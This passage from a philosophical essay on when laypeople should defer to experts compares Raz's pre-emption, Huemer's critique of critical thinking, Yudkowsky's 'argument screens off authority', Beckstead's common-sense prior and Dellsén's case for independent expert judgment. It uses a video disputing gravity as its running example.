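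Lackey's most serious objection is that pre-emption leaves people without a defence against a bad authority. A person who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that trusting the group is the best way to the truth, because the group taught them the beliefs on which they base that judgement. Zagzebski's account seems to make their racist beliefs rational. Lackey also imagines a churchgoer who regards a pastor as a moral authority and hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. Under pre-emption, the churchgoer would have to set aside everything they know about women.

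In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey later added an objection about exploitative experts. Hexsel replies that a narrower version of pre-emption doesn't leave people vulnerable to such experts.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann argues that laypeople shouldn't reject an expert's judgment merely because it is outrageous, since some outrageous judgments are true. For example, general relativity implies that a clock on a high shelf runs slightly faster than one on the floor, which sounds odd. Grundmann thinks that pre-emption still allows laypeople to reject some outrageous judgments on other grounds.

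In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip thinks Lackey's objection works better against trusting a single expert than against trusting a large majority of them. Genuine experts would hardly ever agree on something obviously absurd, and if they did, it isn't clear that a layperson should refuse to believe them.

Raz's argument also assumes that the layperson can't tell when the authority is likely to be wrong. Suppose that the layperson has special insight in 4 of the 44 disagreements, and is right in 3 of those 4. A layperson who overruled the authority only in those 4 cases would score 82 instead of 80. The churchgoer has such insight from a lifetime of knowing women, but the viewer has hardly any about gravity. Pre-emption is therefore more plausible for physics than for the pastor's moral teaching.

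Under pre-emption, the viewer should go on believing in gravity if the viewer's authorities are physicists. But if the viewer already regards the speaker as the authority, nothing the viewer learned at school can count against the speaker's mistake.

### Credulity, scepticism and critical thinking

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares three strategies for an ordinary person who wants to form a true belief about a public controversy:

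- *Credulity* means finding out what most experts believe and believing it too.
- *Scepticism* means suspending judgment straight away.
- *Critical Thinking* means assessing the arguments and evidence oneself, without giving any weight to who endorses them.

Textbooks usually recommend Critical Thinking. Huemer compares this to choosing a measuring device that is right 60 per cent of the time over one that is right 80 per cent.

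If the experts agree, a critical thinker who reaches the same view gains nothing over Credulity. One who reaches a different view is probably wrong, and one who can't decide has probably missed a true belief. If the experts are divided, a critical thinker who stays undecided could have suspended judgment at the start. One who reaches an answer is relying on their own judgment about a question that better-informed people have failed to settle.

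Huemer adds a puzzle about a student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studied the nature of morality carefully and reached a firm conclusion. Few professors would adopt this conclusion just because the student had. But if the student's method isn't reliable enough for the professor to accept the conclusion, it is hard to see why the student should accept it.

Physicists agree that gravity exists, so Huemer would advise the viewer to believe them. His advice is less definite if the speaker makes a better argument. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain, and the speaker might conclude that the accepted law of gravity is wrong. Most physicists think that galaxies contain unseen matter, but a minority would rather change the law. Huemer says that the size of the majority a person should require before believing it depends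 on how much they want to avoid false beliefs compared with gaining true ones.

In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya (2013) replies that people can't practise Credulity without thinking critically, because they have to identify the relevant experts and find out what most of them believe. Huemer uses "Critical Thinking" to mean judging the arguments on the issue itself, not the experts, so the disagreement is partly verbal. But Vaidya is right that Credulity still takes some skill. The speaker in the video may also quote people with doctorates, and the viewer has to notice that they are few or that their doctorates are in other subjects.

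Vaidya also argues that many public controversies are about values, on which it isn't clear that anyone is an expert. Nguyen's account of cognitive islands suggests that outsiders may have no way to test a moral adviser. In a 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, even philosophers' moral judgments about a set of cases varied with the order in which they read the cases. Vaidya adds that democratic decisions need citizens' *assent*, meaning that citizens accept a conclusion because they understand and accept the reasons for it.

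These points are strong when the question is abortion or gun control, but they have little bearing on whether masses attract each other. They also matter when a decision depends on both facts and values. An epidemiologist knows how a virus spreads but, as Worsnip notes, has no special authority on how to balance the risk of infection against disruption to a child's schooling.

Huemer allows Critical Thinking on personal decisions that no expert has considered, and when a person has good reason to believe that bias makes the experts less reliable than that person. The second exception requires more than the possibility of bias. If the speaker said that physicists defend gravity to keep their jobs, the viewer would still need evidence that ordinary people judge the question with less bias than physicists do.

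### Weighing the argument and the authority

Combining one's own judgment with the expert's looks better than using either alone. If we apply Raz's argument to the same figures as before, the authority and the layperson are both right on 48 questions and both wrong on 8. They are right about 86 per cent of the time when they agree, and the authority is right about 73 per cent of the time when they disagree.

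Someone who knew only their own opinion and the authority's, and weighed them correctly, would always side with the authority, but would be less confident when the two disagreed. Raz's argument therefore counts only against people who give their own opinion too much weight. Huemer thinks that most people do this, and that the small gain from weighing both opinions isn't worth the risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that an expert's reputation adds little once we have a good enough argument. If a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager each make a surprising claim about rocks, it is reasonable to believe the geologist more. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist's advantage nearly disappears.

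Yudkowsky explains this by a chain of causes. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and these arguments tend to convince experts. Someone who knows the arguments fully therefore learns almost nothing more from the fact that they convinced an expert. In symbols,

P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

His analogy is a pavement that gets slippery when a sprinkler runs. The sprinkler is on for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery for 90 per cent of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance that the pavement is slippery at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90 per cent, and learning that it is night should not change that estimate.

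Yudkowsky says that this works only for listeners who can follow the technical arguments; to others, they are "just impressive noises". Even then, experts keep a slight advantage because they are more likely to know of evidence on the other side. A commenter adds that the arguments people give are often only a small part of what convinced them. In a comment, Yudkowsky says that someone who tries to check the evidence on global warming themselves will do even worse than someone who tries to choose an authority.

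The viewer knows how convincing the speaker's argument seemed, which also depends on the speaker's skill, but not how good it is. The equation therefore doesn't apply, and the physicists' opinion still matters a great deal. As Alexander learned from Velikovsky and his rivals, finding such a case convincing is only weak evidence that it is right.

Listeners can find it hard to tell whether they are following an argument. Another commenter observes that popular cranks succeed partly because their audiences wrongly believe they understand the technical points. Listeners can test their understanding better by trying to use the argument than by judging how clear it feels. A viewer who can't say what the density theory predicts for a stone in a vacuum hasn't understood enough of it to overrule a physicist.

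In *Common sense as a prior*, Nick Beckstead proposes a rule for people who can't settle a question by their own reasoning: "Believe what you think a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe". The reader should imagine that these people have the reader's evidence and are trying to be accurate. They should be trustworthy by signs that many people would accept, such as success in a field that depends on good judgment, because people who merely impress the reader often share the reader's blind spots. As a rough guide, Beckstead suggests the top tenth of people with an elite university education. On physics, this group would mostly defer to physicists.

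Beckstead imagines an ordinary pupil who loses a debate with the world's smartest creationist. The pupil should hardly change their mind about evolution, because they know that people on either side could beat them. The beliefs of trustworthy people are better evidence than the outcome of one debate. The same applies to the viewer, who would probably lose an argument with the speaker.

Beckstead also gives more weight to people's conclusions than to their stated reasons, because people can be right without knowing why. Villagers in Java treated children's night blindness by dropping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. They then fed the child the rest of the liver, though they didn't consider this part of the treatment. Liver is rich in vitamin A, so eating it was probably what helped.

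The weakness of Beckstead's rule is that people have to guess what the coalition would think of their evidence, and they can easily imagine it agreeing with them. His safeguard is to try to convince members of the coalition by fair means. A speaker who can't convince physicists or other careful people doesn't make up for that by getting a million views on a video site.

Beckstead thinks his rule is weakest when ignoring accepted opinion could bring a large benefit with little downside, and the result will soon be clear. For example, someone who thinks they have invented a better paper aeroplane should throw it to find out.

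### Thinking for the benefit of others

Huemer raises a problem with his own advice to defer to experts. Most experts on reasoning recommend critical thinking, so a layperson who deferred to them would reject his conclusion. Huemer answers that he is addressing those experts, who have to assess his argument on its merits before laypeople can defer to them. Vaidya warns that if everyone deferred, a field would eventually have only inherited opinions and no experts.

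In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén argues that experts should judge questions in their field independently even when doing so doesn't make their own beliefs more accurate. Their independence makes any consensus they reach more reliable, and everyone else depends on that consensus.

Suppose a field has eleven experts, one who is right 80 per cent of the time and ten who are right 70 per cent of the time. If the ten copy the best one, each becomes more accurate, but the group is right only 80 per cent of the time. If all eleven judge independently, the majority is right about 93 per cent of the time.

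Dellsén applies this to climate scientists' agreement that humans are warming the planet. Their agreement would be worth no more than the opinion of a few leading scientists if the rest were like Goldman's blind followers. But Dellsén thinks climate scientists are fairly independent and often base their conclusions on different kinds of evidence.

Experts don't have to give up accuracy for other people's sake. Each of the eleven can report an independent judgment to the others and then believe whatever the majority reports. They will be right 93 per cent of the time, which is more often than if they copied the best expert. The danger is that experts will look at their colleagues' answers before giving their own.

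Dellsén also doubts the defence of independent thought, going back to John Stuart Mill, that disagreement helps people find the truth. Dellsén replies that disagreement can also waste effort. For example, from the late nineteenth century until the 1920s, German research on vision was split between followers of Hermann von Helmholtz and followers of Ewald Hering, and neither side seriously considered the compromises that outsiders suggested.

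The other defence is that people can only understand things by thinking for themselves. Dellsén agrees they have to see how the facts fit together, but says they can do this while trusting their teacher completely.

Matheson puts more value on what a beginner gains by working through the reasons. A logic student may at first believe that a rule is valid because the professor says so, and later see why it must be. Knowing the reasons also helps people respond to new information. Someone who believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable friend said so may hear that some studies of the question were flawed. If they don't know whether the friend relied on those studies, they can't tell whether to change their mind.

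Matheson still advises beginners to defer on what to believe, because their own reasoning can easily lead them away from the truth. The viewer can therefore keep believing in gravity while looking for the mistake in the video. If they discover that objects float only because water has weight, they will understand gravity better. If they find no mistake, they don't need to change their belief. Dellsén's argument doesn't require the viewer to judge the video, but a physicist whom people ask about it should examine the video's argument personally instead of repeating what colleagues say.

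### How people learn what counts as reasonable

People's ideas of what it means to be reasonable may depend on whether the feedback they get is mostly social or mostly empirical. One hypothesis is that people who are usually corrected by others come to think that being reasonable means believing what respectable people accept. People who usually discover their mistakes when machines or materials don't behave as expected would come to think that it means predicting what will happen. English speakers use the word in both ways. A reasonable request is one that other people ought to accept, while a reasonable estimate is one that should turn out to be close.

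Ruby makes a similar distinction in *Causal Reality vs Social Reality*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. In "causal reality", the external world determines what happens, while in "social reality", what other people think of something matters most. Someone choosing materials for a house can compare the cost and durability of brick and stone, or ask what the neighbours will think. In the second case, they may never consider stone if nobody nearby has used it.

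Ruby thinks that most people live mainly in social reality, and that this explains why they don't protest for more research on ageing and disease. Ruby doesn't say why some people live mainly in social reality and others don't, so the hypothesis about feedback goes beyond the post.

One of Ruby's signs of social reality is that a person can't fault an argument but asks whether any experts support it. Hardwig, Huemer and Beckstead would all advise the viewer of the gravity video to ask that question. So one can't tell from the question alone which standard a person uses.

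When respected people's opinions lead to failed predictions, someone who treats those opinions as evidence should come to trust them less, but someone for whom being reasonable simply means agreeing with respected people has no such reason to change. Ruby accepts that other people's opinions are often evidence, but adds that they aren't "reality itself".

A commenter on the post notes that street protests are not an obviously effective way to end disease, so people who stay at home may still understand causes well. The commenter also owns ten unopened cases of Soylent, a meal-replacement drink, and suspects that its marketing to "contrarian nerds" mattered more than its convenience. People can value prediction and evidence because their friends do. The commenter says it is an empirical question whether reading LessWrong makes anyone live more in causal reality.

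In *Outside the Laboratory*, Yudkowsky suggests that even people who run experiments for a living may treat testing as a social convention. He imagines an apprentice shepherd who can count sheep but is baffled when asked how many apples there are, having learned a routine without understanding numbers. Yudkowsky thinks the same of a scientist who runs careful experiments at work but believes in a spirit world, on the grounds that no observation could settle the matter. In his view, this scientist follows a workplace convention without seeing that finding out about anything requires observing it.

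If Yudkowsky is right, regular contact with experiments isn't enough to give people a standard based on prediction. Scientists also get a lot of social feedback, since journals and colleagues expect them to follow certain methods.

But the scientist's belief in spirits is weak evidence of what they understand. They may know exactly why experiments work and think that spirits leave no trace, or they may say they believe mainly to express loyalty to a religious community. Yudkowsky does have a good reply to people who say that spirits have spoken to them: they are reporting an observation, and have to ask how much more likely that observation would be if spirits existed than if they didn't. The essay offers no data on how many scientists think this way.

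Shtulman's results fit the hypothesis, because the students' confidence depended on how many people they thought agreed with them, not on whether they could cite evidence. But Shtulman studied only undergraduates and didn't compare them with people who get more of their feedback from machines. Even comparing electricians with lawyers would not be enough to test the hypothesis, since people who already care about whether things work may be more likely to become electricians.

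A better test would follow apprentice electricians and law students from before their training until some years after it. Researchers could ask both groups about subjects neither had studied, using claims that respected people accept but that have led to failed predictions. If training changes people's general idea of what is reasonable, the two groups' answers should grow further apart even on these subjects.

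Electricians would still have to rely on others after such a change. With a meter, they can correct their beliefs about the voltage of a socket, but not about whether lead balls attract each other. An electrician watching the gravity video might be quicker than a lawyer to ask what the speaker's theory predicts, but both would have to rely on someone else's account of what happened when Cavendish brought the lead balls together.
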